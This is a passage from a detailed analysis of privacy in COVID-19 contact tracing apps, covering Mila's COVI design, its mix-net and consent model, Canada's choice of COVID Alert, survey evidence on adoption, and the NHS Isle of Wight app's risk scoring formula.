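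Huang and colleagues built a similar attack on Android phones and tested it against the DP-3T system. The attacker divides the recorded codes among several new accounts, sees which account gets an alert, and divides that account's codes again until only one is left. Using a simulation and data on visits to shops and other places, Huang and colleagues estimated that about 10,000 monitoring points could expose between 5% and 40% of infected users in a large city such as Houston. The attacker would also need cameras at those points to link a phone to a face. This is a large operation for an individual, but Huang and colleagues had in mind places such as cafés and petrol stations, and a company with many branches already has the premises and often the cameras.

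Technical measures can make these attacks harder but cannot prevent them, so the developers looked to law and economics. One idea was to give businesses some of the information they wanted legally. A hotel that received approximate information about local outbreaks from a public health app would have less reason to spy on its guests, particularly if spying were illegal.

### What graded messages add

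Under binary tracing, these attacks reveal health information only about people who have tested positive and agreed to share the result. COVI users would have sent risk messages even if they had not been diagnosed, so a hotel using the ten-account method would have learned something about many of its guests, including some who were never infected.

How much a message revealed would have depended on the risk level it carried. A positive test pushed the estimate towards the maximum, so the developers considered sending such a level equivalent to disclosing the test result. A middling level would have been harder to interpret, because it could come from the user's own cough or from contact with someone who had one. An employer or hotel might still have acted on it, even though the person was probably healthy.

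Messages arrived up to a day after an encounter, so a shop could not have seen a customer's risk level while the customer was at the till. But the delay would not have protected hotel guests or employees, because the hotel or employer could have used its guest register or shift records to identify them later.

The developers also ruled out a central server for matching contacts, because so many users would send messages that it would have collected data on nearly everyone with the app. They concluded that graded messages were incompatible even with the compromise then popular in Europe, in which only diagnosed users upload their contacts.

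### Sixteen risk levels

The risk messages could identify their senders if they were too detailed. The developers give the extreme case of a message containing the sender's social insurance number, which would make encrypting its delivery pointless. A very precise risk estimate can also help identify the sender, since few other people would have exactly the same one. COVI therefore rounded every estimate to one of 16 levels, which takes four bits. The Google-Apple system allowed three bits, or eight levels.

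COVI's messages use only 16 risk levels, so Bob can plausibly deny having sent a particular message. In the White Paper's simulations, the developers set the boundaries so that each level was about equally common. Someone who meets 32 people in a day can then expect about two of them to have any given level. The protection is weaker for people with few contacts. If Alice meets three people, the chance that all three have different levels is (15/16) × (14/16), or about 82%. She still does not know which level belongs to whom, but she might guess if one of them was coughing.

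Several messages from one sender are much easier to recognise. If Alice and Bob meet every day and Bob develops symptoms, his phone sends an update for each of their recent encounters. Someone with a hacked app can infer that a group of similar updates came from one person. Each update also contains more information than a single risk level because it gives both the old level and the new one. There are 16 × 15 = 240 possible changes, and a large jump is rare when most people are healthy.

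COVI's predictor used clues in the risk messages to group those that probably came from the same person. A hacked app could do the same and add the exact time and place of each encounter.

The risk levels could also be used to mark people. The developers describe an attack in which a dishonest authority that controls the servers places a device near certain people and has it send them a very unusual risk level. Some of these people have volunteered their data for research, so their phones later upload the levels they have received. The authority searches the uploads for the unusual level and can then identify those people's records and, in some cases, the area where they live. The developers tried to prevent this by making sure that no level was unusual. There were only 16 levels and the predictor regularly used all of them, so a marker would look like an ordinary message. Outsiders could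 check that the predictor used every level because it was public.

### Three ways to deliver a message

The developers compared three systems for sending a risk message from one user's phone to another's: the Google-Apple system, the TCN Coalition's protocol, and their own combination of Bluetooth software from Britain's National Health Service with a mix-net. A mix-net is a chain of servers that shuffles messages to hide who sent them. To keep an authority from working out who had met whom, a system has to hide either who sends each message or who collects it.

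In the Google-Apple system, Alice's phone downloads all the keys for her region, each with a risk level attached, so the server's operator cannot tell which ones concern her. TCN works similarly, but its reports can cover shorter periods, such as six hours.

This method suits binary tracing because few people upload keys on any one day. A key is 16 bytes long, so a person who uploads 14 daily keys adds 224 bytes to everyone's download. For the 6,294 new German cases in the DP-3T group's calculation, that comes to about 1.4 megabytes. If a million users of a proactive app uploaded keys on the same day, every phone would have to download 224 megabytes, although dividing the country into regions would reduce this.

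Publishing so many keys also reduces privacy. A binary app exposes a day's codes to linking only for people who test positive, while a proactive app built the same way would do so for everyone whose risk level changed.

| | What it hides | What remains visible | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-Apple | Which messages a user collects | Up to a day of a sender's codes, linked together | Large downloads, no advance consent, no access to phone location |
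| TCN | Which messages a user collects | A few hours of a sender's codes, linked together | Large downloads, poor Bluetooth contact between iPhones when the app is in the background |
| NHS Bluetooth with mix-net | Who sent each message | Which mailboxes a user checks, and how many | Several servers, at least one of which must be honest |

The Google-Apple system worked best with the phones' own Bluetooth software, but its rules did not suit COVI. At release, it required an app to get the user's explicit permission each time it retrieved keys to share (InfoQ, 2020). COVI needed users to agree once, in advance, so that their phones could send updates whenever their risk estimates changed. If a user had to approve every update, contacts would not receive it until the user next checked the phone. Each request would also show the user that their risk had changed, although the developers had decided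 not to display risk levels because people might react badly to a number.

The rest of the system was also designed for senders with a diagnosis. Apple's documentation provides for sharing the keys of people with a confirmed or probable case, while undiagnosed people can only receive warnings. Google's terms of 4 May (Google, 2020) also barred apps from requesting access to a phone's location. COVI planned to estimate the user's rough area from their internet address instead, and its developers hoped that this would be acceptable. The terms also barred apps from requiring personal data as a condition of receiving warnings, but COVI required users to agree to the use of their age, sex and health conditions, a conflict the White Paper does not discuss. Google normally accepted only one app per country, and that app needed a public health authority's endorsement, so COVI's access would have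 depended on a government decision.

When they wrote the White Paper, the developers were discussing these limits with both companies. Apple's documentation now includes a function that lets users authorise one release of their keys in advance. This helps someone waiting for a test result, but COVI would have had to release keys repeatedly. The Android version of the system has been unavailable since Google deprecated it on 18 September 2023, according to Google's *Exposure Notifications API service update*.

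The ban on advance consent slowed COVI down, but it also protected users by preventing apps from publishing healthy people's keys without their noticing. It did not protect them from software mistakes. AppCensus, which checks apps for privacy problems, describes in *Why Google Should Stop Logging Contact-Tracing Data* how Google's version wrote tracing data to a system log that hundreds of other apps could read. AppCensus called this an implementation error, not an inherent flaw of such systems.

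### How the mix-net worked

COVI's developers chose the third option for the first version of the app. It gives every encounter its own mailboxes on a server, one for messages from Bob to Alice and one for the other direction. With three mix servers, a message from Bob travels as follows:

1. When the two meet, their phones agree on a secret by a method called Diffie-Hellman. Alice's phone picks a random number *a* and transmits *g*^*a*, and Bob's picks *b* and transmits *g*^*b*, where *g* is a public value in a special kind of arithmetic. Both can now calculate *g*^(*ab*), but an eavesdropper who has heard only the two transmissions cannot.
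2. From the secret, both phones derive a mailbox address *x* and an encryption key. The phones do this separately for each direction.
3. When Bob's risk level for that day changes, his phone encrypts the new level to give a message *m*. It then wraps the address and message in three further layers of encryption, *p*₁(*p*₂(*p*₃(*x*, *m*))), and sends the result to the first server. Each server can remove only its own layer.
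4. The first server removes the outer layer, waits until it has messages from many users, shuffles them and passes on the whole batch. Its operator can see that Bob sent something, but not to which mailbox.
5. The second server does the same. Its operator sees neither Bob nor the mailbox.
6. The third server, which the authority runs, removes the last layer and puts *m* in mailbox *x*. The authority can see the mailbox but not who sent the message.
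7. Alice's phone checks the mailbox and decrypts *m*.

One honest server that shuffles properly is enough to hide the link between Bob and the mailbox, even if most of the operators share what they know, but only if the other servers follow the procedure. If the operator of the first server cooperates with the authority, it can replace every message except Bob's with a meaningless one. The mailboxes that then receive a real message are the ones Bob wrote to.

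The usual defence is for every server to add its own dummy messages, so that Bob's real ones do not stand out. The developers left this out of their first version, and pointed out that anyone could detect the attack by sending test messages to themselves and checking whether they arrived. Such a test would show that somebody was interfering, but by then the authority might already have learned which mailboxes Bob used.

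Because Alice's phone collects messages directly, the authority can count her encounters, though it cannot see whom she met. It could also place Bluetooth devices around a city and have them set up mailboxes with passing phones, as another user's phone would. When Alice's phone later checked those mailboxes, the authority would know which devices she had passed, and so some of the places she had been.

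In a binary app, everybody collects messages but only diagnosed people send them, which is a strong argument for hiding the collectors if only one group can be hidden. In COVI nearly everybody would do both, so a weakness in hiding either group would affect most users. The developers considered also sending users' requests for messages through a mix-net, or hiding both groups in the other two systems, but would not promise that this could work on a national scale. Even if both groups were hidden, a network of false contacts would receive genuine risk messages, and patterns in those messages might show which came from the same person.

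The developers admitted to several other problems:

- Anyone who prepared a modified app in advance could record the time and place of every encounter. The real app deleted this information, so a user who became curious only after receiving a warning could not look it up.
- A business with Bluetooth receivers could follow phones around its premises to within about two metres. The codes changed every 5 to 15 minutes and did not contain a name, but an employer usually knows who sits at which desk.
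- Scammers could imitate the app. People who expected a text message about their test result might give their name, address and health number to a false website.

### Whether the added risk was acceptable

The developers acknowledged that graded messages carried more privacy risk than binary tracing. They considered the added risk acceptable because of the emergency and because they expected machine learning to lower the reproduction number more than binary tracing would. Their evidence at the time was a preliminary simulation of 1,000 people, 60% of whom used the app. They also noted that manual tracers learn the names and phone numbers of a patient's contacts, whereas with a decentralised app only the exposed user would learn of the exposure. They thought law and public opinion were the main restraints on government surveillance, since governments can already follow people through phone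 masts and cameras.

A reader who puts privacy first could reject COVI based on its developers' own account of its weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues concede in their letter that a "privacy maximalist" would be right to reject any decentralised tracing app because of these attacks, and COVI reveals more than binary apps do. The point about phone masts and cameras is of limited use because it concerns governments. A hotel or employer normally has no way to find out whether someone is infected, and the app would give it one.

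Low adoption strengthens the privacy objection. The benefit of a tracing app falls steeply as fewer people use it, but the risk to each user does not, since a hotel with ten accounts can identify Bob however few other people have installed the app. Bob is also easier to pick out among fewer senders. The added risk may have been acceptable at the 60% adoption in COVI's main simulations. At the rates that voluntary apps usually achieved, users would have disclosed more for little or no additional protection.

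### Leaving sensitive contacts untraced

Some people might refuse a tracing app because of a few particular meetings. Benthall, Hatna and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy and contact tracing efficacy*, give the examples of an affair, an interview for another job on a supposed sick day, a visit to a psychiatrist and political activity that an employer should not know about. They argue that people worry less about contacts with family, friends and colleagues, because everyone in those groups already knows about them. The sensitive contacts tend to be with people outside those groups, and these are also the contacts that carry disease between communities. An app that left them out might therefore seem much less useful.

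The researchers tested this in a simulated epidemic. They placed people on a grid, connected each to four neighbours, and moved one end of 10% of the roughly 4,000 connections to a random person. The moved connections represented distant, privacy-sensitive contacts, and the rest represented close contacts. Each day, some connections became meetings at which the virus could spread. Anyone who developed symptoms was tested at once, and the tracing system then tested that person's recorded contacts from the previous ten days. Infected contacts went into quarantine, and the system tested their contacts as well.

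The total share of contacts traced was

*T* = 0.1*q* + 0.9*r*

where *q* is the share of distant contacts traced and *r* the share of close ones. The researchers ran 57 combinations of *q* and *r* 1,408 times each, about 80,000 simulations in total.

When the system traced more than about half of all contacts, it made almost no difference whether they were close or distant. Below half, tracing distant contacts was slightly better. At *T* = 0.4, tracing about 180 distant contacts rather than as many close ones reduced the share of simulations that ended in a large epidemic by about two percentage points. The number of contacts traced had a much greater effect. Benthall and colleagues explain that a distant contact may bring the virus into a new community, but once people there develop symptoms, the system can trace the outbreak through their close contacts. They recommend that designers consider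 letting users keep some contacts "off the record" if this would persuade more people to install the app.

The researchers add that the model is too simple for its numbers to guide policy. The network never changes, the tests are always right, and everyone with symptoms gets a test immediately. Their recommendation also depends on how many people would install an app because of such an option, which they did not study. App-based tracing would also have difficulty reaching the range in which distant contacts hardly matter. Tracing half of all contacts requires about 71% of the population to use the app, since both people in a contact need it (0.71² ≈ 0.5), and even COVI's main simulations assumed lower uptake. Below this level, distant contacts have a small value.

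COVI had no option to leave out a single meeting, but users could turn off the app or the phone before a sensitive one. Of the three delivery systems, the one with the mix-net was best suited to such an option, because each encounter had its own mailboxes, which the phone could leave unused. Under the Google-Apple system, one published key covered a whole day. But COVI users would have had to decide during the meeting or soon after, because the app did not store encounter times and could not have shown them later which one to remove.

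## COVI's consent model and Canada's decision against the app

No design could fully prevent COVI's risk messages from revealing information about their senders, so users needed to know what they were agreeing to. The developers planned to ask for consent at three points and to set up a non-profit to hold the data that volunteers shared for research. In June 2020 the Canadian government decided not to endorse the app. It launched a simpler one, COVID Alert, at the end of July. That app's record gives some idea of how far strong privacy protection encourages people to use contact tracing.

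### Three consents

Users had to give the first consent during installation before they could use the app. According to the *COVI White Paper*, it covered the random codes that phones exchange, the user's risk level and a rough history of the areas the user had been in. It also covered the health profile, symptoms and habits that the predictor needed, and this information stayed on the phone.

Under this first consent, the app would also send COVI Canada, the planned non-profit, pseudonymous data on how people used it, such as whether they had finished setting it up. The developers called this necessary because the app needed many users, and they could not fix a confusing set-up screen without knowing that people gave up there. This is a broad reading of "necessary", since almost any information about users might help an organisation attract more of them.

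If Bob tested positive, the app would confirm the result with the health authority and then ask for a second consent, to use that result. If he agreed, his risk level would rise close to the maximum and the app would send it to his recent contacts' phones. If he refused, the app would presumably keep sending risk messages based on his symptoms, because he had agreed to those at installation.

The third consent was optional. Users could agree, at installation or later, to send a packet of data to COVI Canada about once a day, and could change their minds at any time. Researchers would use the packets to train the predictor and the epidemic simulator, and to produce statistics for governments.

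### Why sharing training data was optional

Privacy laws usually let an organisation require the data that its service needs. COVI's developers thought they needed users' data for training, because they expected a predictor trained only on simulated people to be moderately effective at best. They could therefore have made sharing that data a condition of using the app.

COVI's developers decided against requiring people to share their data. They needed a certain amount of data but not any particular person's, so they concluded that necessity could justify asking everyone to share but not requiring anyone to.

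This usefully refines data minimisation, which normally treats a type of data as either necessary or not. But it works best when volunteers resemble everyone else. The developers expected that users might be younger, richer, better educated and more urban than the population, and that a model fitted to them could give other people worse advice. They proposed giving more weight to records from underrepresented groups. Weighting cannot help much if a group has hardly any volunteers, and in a small group each member's records are close to necessary.

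### What volunteers would have sent

Each daily packet would have contained:

- the user's age in a ten-year band, sex and existing illnesses
- reported symptoms and any certified diagnosis
- the number and duration of contacts, with the date and risk level of each
- the types of places visited, such as a home or a grocery store, but not which ones
- a random identifier

The developers compared this data to the de-identified records in a clinical trial database and called it highly sensitive. They did not count the contacts as identifying information, because a person's contacts change from day to day. But someone who knew that Bob had stayed home all week and then gone to a funeral with forty people might recognise his record. The list of place types is puzzling, because COVI planned to estimate location only from a phone's internet address, which cannot normally distinguish a grocery store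 from the street outside.

The random identifier allowed volunteers to withdraw, because the server could use it to find and delete their records. Anyone with access to the server could also use it to link one person's packets from many days. A system without identifiers would have been more private but could not have deleted anyone's records on request.

COVI was designed to send location data separately, in two kinds of message. The first contained an area the user had passed through, the date, the user's risk level and a score for how much the user went out and took precautions. The second contained the user's home area, the area and date of an encounter, and the risk level received from the other person. Both went through a mix-net to a server, which was to add them to its totals immediately and discard the originals. Health officials could then see where high-risk people were going and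 how infection moved between districts.

The areas were the Canada Post zones identified by the first half of a postal code. In 2016 there were 1,641, with a median population of about 20,000. Only 25 had fewer than 100 residents, and the app would have combined these under a single code.

### Groups of at least 100

The developers aimed to make the statistics for governments *k*-anonymous with *k* = 100, meaning that every combination of identifying details in a table would apply to at least 100 people.

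Suppose a table lists infections by age band, sex and postal zone, and each group must contain at least 100 people. If there are 140 men in their seventies from one zone, the table can include them as a group. If there are only 30, the publisher has to merge them with another group, for example by combining two age bands or two neighbouring zones. Somebody who knows that Bob is in the table, along with his age, sex and zone, can then narrow him down only to a group of 100 or more, so the chance of picking his record is at most 1%.

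This makes Bob's record harder to find, but someone can sometimes still learn about him without finding it. If 95 of the 100 people in his group had tested positive, a neighbour who knew he was in the data could be almost certain that he had too. Several tables can also reveal more together than separately. If one table covers 101 people and another covers the same people without Bob, subtracting the second from the first gives his data. The developers expected health authorities to ask for further statistics during the pandemic, and planned to supply them whenever each answer met the standard "or something comparable", a rule that would not prevent this kind of subtraction.

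The 100 people in a postal zone also included residents who shared no data. At the 60% adoption in COVI's main simulations, a zone with 100 residents would have about 60 users, and only some of them would have chosen to share data. A group of 100 people who had all chosen to share data would have given much better protection.

### Deletion and the data trust

The server would have deleted individual records after at most 90 days. If a volunteer withdrew, deletion would normally take up to 30 days, or 60 at most, because copies remained in backups. Volunteers could withdraw only through the app, so anyone who reset their phone could no longer ask for deletion and would have had to wait for the records to expire.

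COVI Canada would have kept the aggregated statistics and trained models indefinitely, and perhaps also an artificial dataset with patterns similar to the real one's. The White Paper's overview says that all data would be deleted as soon as the pandemic was over, but this can only have meant the individual records. A volunteer who withdrew could not have removed the effect of their data from a model already on other people's phones. The developers planned to use training methods that resist model inversion, in which an attacker works out details of the training data by studying the model's predictions.

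COVI's designers admitted that the protection of individual records was mainly legal. COVI Canada was to hold the records in a data trust, an arrangement in which a trustee controls data on behalf of the people it concerns and must act in their interest. A retired judge would chair the board, and experts in public health, ethics, human rights and privacy would advise it. Only selected AI researchers could use the records, and governments would receive only aggregate data. The trust could not sell the data or let anyone use it for surveillance or to enforce quarantine, and it would close at the end of the pandemic.

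Placing the data in a data trust, COVI Canada, separated it from the government, which many people did not trust with it. But a trust's rules do not stop a court from ordering disclosure or a parliament from changing the law. COVI Canada also had to be in place before the first volunteer sent any data, and the developers were still setting it up when they wrote the White Paper.

### Objections from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute

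The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020), a non-profit research group, responded to the first version of the White Paper, dated 18 May 2020. It praised the developers' account of the risks but thought they had left important questions open.

The institute was concerned that users might feel pressured to share data for training, because the developers had not shown how the app would present the choice. It added that people who refused might face stigma. The White Paper partly addresses these concerns. Refusing did not affect the app's core functions, and the app was not designed to tell users who else had volunteered. But the developers planned to test different messages on users to see which were most effective, and believed that volunteering would improve the advice for people like the volunteer. A message saying so might be accurate and still put pressure on someone with a serious illness.

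COVI's designers warned that an employer might demand to see an employee's screen, and that consent means little to someone who could lose their job by refusing. This was one reason the app did not display risk levels. They also called for further legal protection.

COVI's developers had written that data from a small fraction of the population would already greatly improve epidemic models. The institute also asked how small that fraction was, and whether it was fair for some people to give up their data for everybody's benefit. It doubted that the app was justified in the territories and the Maritime provinces, where there was little COVID-19. The White Paper gives a rough threshold for stopping the epidemic, at least about half the population, but no minimum for training the model. In its discussion of data breaches, it considers a hypothetical server with records on hundreds of thousands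 of people, or around 1% of Canadians. It argues that the possible benefit was too great not to try, but this does not address whether the app was justified in a province with few cases.

The institute also questioned whether the simulated training data represented all the communities that would use the app, and pointed out that outsiders could not check this because the developers had not released the code or the data. It worried that early users would trust a predictor that had not yet been trained on real people's data. The developers intended to correct the simulator with volunteers' data, but that would not have helped the first users. They promised in July to release the code and models, and published a detailed description of the simulator in October, when the app was no longer going ahead.

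The institute could not tell who would be accountable if the app caused harm, and asked whether Mila or the government would be responsible if it failed. It also wanted the developers, managers and overseers to be clearly separate. The White Paper makes COVI Canada accountable for the app and its data. A volunteer could therefore complain to COVI Canada about a leak, but this does not settle who would compensate a user whom the app wrongly told to stay at home, or one who infected a relative after the app wrongly suggested a low risk.

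Finally, the institute feared that COVI would set a precedent, and that governments might turn to contact tracing for other social problems. COVI Canada was to be dismantled, but the technology would remain for what the developers called "future similar situations". The developers also wanted to set a precedent, but for voluntary and decentralised systems. They hoped their citizen-led approach, with its strong privacy, would influence how society dealt with other large problems. The institute worried that later users might keep the tracing and drop those conditions.

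The institute also asked how the developers had chosen *k*. The developers did not justify the number 100, although a suitable value depends on how many people volunteer and how sensitive the statistics are.

### The commissioners' principles

On 7 May 2020, before the White Paper came out, Canada's federal, provincial and territorial privacy commissioners jointly advised governments on tracing apps. Their nine principles appear in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Supporting public health, building public trust* (2020). Several go further than asking for consent and security:

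- People must be free not to use the app, and must be able to consent separately to each public health purpose.
- Governments should choose the least intrusive option for the purpose, or explain why they need more data.
- If a government cannot show that its app is effective, it should shut it down and destroy the data.
- An independent body, such as a privacy commissioner, should oversee the app.

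COVI's developers wrote that they had worked with the federal commissioner's office from the beginning and that the app complied with the principles. Its compliance on separate consent is doubtful. The third consent covered both training the predictor and contributing to the maps of infection for health officials, so a volunteer could not agree to the first and refuse the second. Norway's Smittestopp later faced a similar objection.

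Whether COVI was the least intrusive option depended on how a government defined the app's purpose. A binary app needed much less data, but it could not warn people before anyone had a test result or show health officials how the virus was spreading. The commissioners asked governments to state which of these purposes they intended. They also wanted evidence that an app was likely to work, and the evidence for COVI consisted of simulations.

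### The refusal

On 2 June, several of the developers described contact tracing apps as powerful but controversial in a *Lancet Digital Health* comment, *The need for privacy with public digital contact tracing* (Bengio, Janda and colleagues, 2020). The comment set out the main challenges and a privacy-protecting approach to them, according to the McGill University Health Centre's *COVID-19 pandemic*.

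Two days later, Patriquin (2020) reported on the business news site The Logic that the federal government had ruled out endorsing COVI. The article, *Federal government rules out adoption of Mila Institute's COVID-19 contact-tracing app*, quoted Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano, who confirmed that the government had chosen another technology. Mila had delivered a test version of the app two weeks earlier. It had also appointed two former judges, Louise Arbour and Louise Otis, to lead COVI Canada.

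The reasons for the decision are less certain. Citing one unnamed source who did not have permission to speak publicly, Patriquin reported that the government had privacy concerns about the amount of data COVI would collect, including age, gender, location and medical history, and that several provinces preferred simpler apps. The health minister, Patty Hajdu, had said publicly that some provinces and territories resisted a single national app and that Canadians had to feel comfortable using whichever one the government chose, but she did not give this as a reason for rejecting COVI.

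Mila did not explain the decision either. In the statement *Science and innovation in times of a pandemic*, Bengio and Pisano acknowledged public concerns about effectiveness and governance, but wrote of the decision only that the government had not retained Mila's approach. In the White Paper's addendum of 14 July, the developers said they would not launch COVI on their own because a second app would split the users.

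Privacy was probably part of the reason Canada rejected COVI, since the government later chose an app that collected very little data. But the anonymous account does not say whether officials objected to the data that stayed on the phone, to the volunteers' records on a server, or to both. Practical considerations, such as Google's usual limit of one app per country, may also have mattered. Richard Janda, a member of COVI's steering committee, compared the outcome to Betamax losing to VHS despite being the better video format. This was the developers' view of their own app, and nobody had compared the two apps on real users.

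### COVID Alert

The government told the federal privacy commissioner on 11 June that it would offer one national app based on the Google-Apple system. COVID Alert, a binary app, launched in Ontario on 31 July. It used code that volunteers at the Canadian company Shopify had written for COVID Shield. Users who tested positive could alert others by entering a one-time key from their province into the app.

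The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy review of the COVID Alert exposure notification application* concluded that the design met all the commissioners' principles. The office judged the risk of identifying a user to be very low but not zero. The server logs kept users' IP addresses for up to three months, or up to two years after suspicious activity, in which case the police might also receive them. The government had described the data as anonymous but removed the word when the commissioner objected. On launch day, the federal and Ontario commissioners supported the app on condition that monitoring continued (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Federal and Ontario privacy commissioners support use of COVID Alert application*, 2020).

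The review also exposed a gap in the law. Because COVID Alert collected so little data, the government believed it held no personal information and that the federal Privacy Act did not apply. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada did not decide whether this was correct, but asked what legal remedy people would have if the government ran a well-designed app badly. COVI's volunteers would have shared much more data, but it would have been hard to argue that privacy law did not cover it.

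The commissioner also found that an employer or shop might demand that people use the app or show whether it had warned them, and that it was unclear whether Canadian law prohibited this. Australia had made it an offence to require anyone to use its app, and Swiss law protected people who chose not to use theirs. The Canadian government only promised to discourage the practice. The commissioner recommended changing the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), the main federal privacy law for businesses, so that people could enforce their right not to use the app. The government introduced bills to replace the privacy part of PIPEDA in November 2020 and June 2022, but the first lapsed with the 2021 election and the second when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

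### How much COVID Alert achieved

Health Canada and the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Evaluation of the National COVID-19 Exposure Notification App* (2022) covers the app's first year. By late July 2021, people had downloaded the app 6.6 million times, but it had only 3.23 million active users, about 8.5% of the population. If active users were spread evenly, both people would have had the app in fewer than 1% of contacts. Alberta, British Columbia, Yukon and Nunavut never adopted it.

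Few infected users could send a warning. Provinces generated one-time keys for about 5% of recorded cases, and users entered keys for 3.7%. People who received a key usually used it, but health units were often too busy to hand them out, and patients had to obtain and enter the key while ill. When the US state of Colorado began sending its codes automatically by text message, the number of codes sent rose from 20 to 5,000 a day.

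Between April and July 2021, users who entered keys triggered more than 66,000 notifications. The evaluators could link 640 of these, about 1%, to someone who then tested positive and entered their own key. More of the people notified must have been infected, since many infected people never received a key. A McGill University study estimated that from March to July the app prevented between 6,284 and 10,894 infections in six provinces, less than 1% of recorded cases.

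COVI might have avoided part of the problem with keys, because the app would have sent risk messages based on symptoms without waiting for a province to act. But it would have depended just as much on adoption and would have asked users for more information.

Like the Dutch CoronaMelder, COVID Alert collected so little data that it was difficult to evaluate. It did not start collecting performance data until the week of 9 February 2021, according to the Government of Canada's *COVID Alert privacy notice (Google-Apple Exposure Notification)*. The government has since retired the app. Health Canada and the Public Health Agency of Canada recommended that designers of a future app explore collecting more data, including personal information, while keeping privacy central. COVI's third consent was one way to do this, since officials could have learned from volunteers without collecting the same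 data from everyone. It would also have met the commissioners' demand for evidence better than COVID Alert did in its first six months.

### Did privacy persuade people to use the app?

COVI's developers argued that an app needs strong privacy protection because people who do not trust it will not install it. Gao, Lang and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of downloading and reasons for not downloading COVID-19 contact tracing*, provide some evidence on this. They surveyed 4,503 Canadian adults between 27 October and 2 November 2020. Of these, 31% had downloaded COVID Alert or, in Alberta, the province's own app. The other 3,109 chose their reasons from a list and could select more than one:

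| Reason for not downloading | Share |
|---|---|
| Concerned about privacy | 47% |
| Did not trust the government to collect personal data | 46% |
| Did not think the app would be effective | 28% |
| Had too few contacts to need it | 25% |
| Thought the app collected too much data | 23% |
| Did not know about the app | 15% |

This supports the developers' claim that fear for privacy keeps people away. But the apps these people turned down collected little data, and COVID Alert had the privacy commissioner's approval. Half of them lived in Alberta, where people had a different app and were more likely to mention privacy than people in most other provinces. The national figure is therefore weaker evidence about COVID Alert than it appears.

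Distrust was also hard to overcome. Gao and colleagues asked people outside Alberta who did not have the app whether they might download it later. Those who said they did not trust the government with their data had 70% lower odds of considering it than those who did not give this reason, after adjusting for factors such as education and politics. The odds were 38% lower for people who mentioned privacy in general, and three times as high for people who had not heard of the app.

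Politics also mattered. Among respondents who called themselves very liberal, 47% had downloaded an app, compared with 9% of those who called themselves very conservative. Both groups had the same apps to choose from, so the privacy of the design cannot explain the difference. The survey is limited because its panel was better educated than the population and more likely to have downloaded an app, and because people may cite privacy when they are not interested enough to install one.

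Other surveys ranked the reasons differently. In research collected by Health Canada and the Public Health Agency of Canada, privacy was the main reason for 23% of people who did not intend to download a tracing app in August 2020 and 15% in October. A lack of interest or need was the main reason for 36% in August and 40% in October. Privacy was again the top reason in a February 2021 survey. *Public Perspectives on Exposure Notification Apps* describes a Quebec survey of 959 people in May and June 2021, in which the main reasons were having few contacts and doubting that the app worked.

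Nearly half of the people in the Quebec survey wrongly believed that COVID Alert tracked their location. In a national survey, 52% did not believe the government's assurances that the app did not track location. Many Canadians therefore judged the app by what they assumed a government would do, and better encryption could not change that. COVI Canada's independence from government might have reassured some of them, but COVI would also have had to ask about their illnesses, explain why it needed this information, and persuade them that their answers stayed on the phone.

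## The NHS app in England: scoring risk with central data and then without it

England had two contact tracing apps in 2020. In May, NHSX, the government unit for digital technology in the health service, tested a centralised app on the Isle of Wight. It scored people's risk from the symptoms that other users reported. In September, NHS Test and Trace launched a decentralised app for England and Wales, which used the Google-Apple system and acted on positive tests. Researchers wrote the scoring formulas for both apps by hand, whereas COVI used a trained neural network. Millions of people used the second app, so its scores, unlike COVI's, could later be compared with real users' test results.

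### The Isle of Wight trial

Christophe Fraser, an Oxford epidemiologist whose team advised NHSX, described the trial to the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic in *Witness Statement of Professor Christophe Fraser* (2025). Islanders could download the app from 7 May, and more than 54,000 did, about 38% of the population. When a user reported symptoms, the phone uploaded its record of recent contacts to a central database, and the server updated each contact's risk score. Anyone whose score reached a threshold was advised to follow extra restrictions for 14 days.

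The app fell between the binary and proactive designs because it warned people before anyone had a test result, but only after somebody reported feeling ill. NHSX relied on self-reports because they were fast and did not burden a testing service that had only just started. Fraser's team simulated a version that sent contacts a provisional "amber" warning as soon as someone reported symptoms, then a red or green one after the test. With these warnings, some social distancing and 56% of the population using the app, the simulated epidemic came under control.

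Self-reports produced far more alerts than manual tracing did. Between 6 and 28 May, manual tracers received reports of 160 cases on the island and notified 163 people, while 1,524 people reported symptoms to the app, which notified 1,188. Even if all 160 cases had used the app, about nine in ten of its reports came from other people. Some of them may have had COVID-19 without being tested, but others probably had colds, and their contacts stayed at home unnecessarily. According to Fraser, one lesson of the trial was that a national app should not trace contacts from self-reported symptoms.

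The island had one of the fastest-growing epidemics in England just before the launch and one of the lowest reproduction numbers just afterwards. Fraser considers this consistent with a large benefit, but thinks that benefit is difficult to prove from a single small place. The island's test and trace service started at the same time, so the app's effect cannot be separated from that of testing and manual tracing using these figures.

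### How the first app scored an encounter

The formula appears in *Risk scoring calculation for the current NHSx contact tracing app* (Briers, Charalambides and Holmes, 2020). Suppose Bob reports symptoms, and his phone has recorded an encounter with Alice. The risk to Alice from that encounter is

risk = *α* × *c* × *D* × *I* × *t*

- *α* is a weight for Bob himself, which could reflect his age or how severe his symptoms are. The first version set it to 1 for everyone.
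- *c* adjusts for the setting, such as whether the two met indoors. The example below sets it to 1.
- *D* is the distance factor, min(1, 1/*d*²), where *d* is the distance in metres estimated from the Bluetooth signal. It is 1 at up to one metre and 0.25 at two metres.
- *I* is Bob's likely infectiousness at the time, exp(−½((*x* + 0.3)/2.75)²), where *x* is the number of days since noon on the day his symptoms began. It is negative for earlier encounters, and *I* peaks about seven hours before that noon.
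- *t* is the length of the encounter in minutes.

If Alice sat two metres from Bob for ten minutes, one day before his symptoms began, *D* is 0.25 and *I* is about 0.97:

risk = 1 × 1 × 0.25 × 0.97 × 10 ≈ 2.4

The server added up the scores of all Alice's encounters with Bob from seven days before his symptoms onward. It then added her scores from anyone else who had reported symptoms. The threshold was 1.83, so this one encounter was enough to trigger a warning.

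Briers and colleagues chose 1.83 to match the official guideline, which counted 15 minutes at two metres as a risky contact. They calculated it for a contact three days from the start of symptoms, when *I* is only about 0.49 (15 × 0.25 × 0.49 ≈ 1.83). This made the app much stricter than the guideline around the start of symptoms, when about seven minutes at two metres, or less than two minutes at one metre, was enough for a warning.

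If Bob then tested negative, the server could remove his contribution from everyone's score and tell people who had fallen below the threshold that they could go out. Alice might still have to stay at home if she had met another person with symptoms. The method treated a negative result as reliable although tests missed many infections, which the researchers listed as a problem they still had to solve.

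### The case for central data

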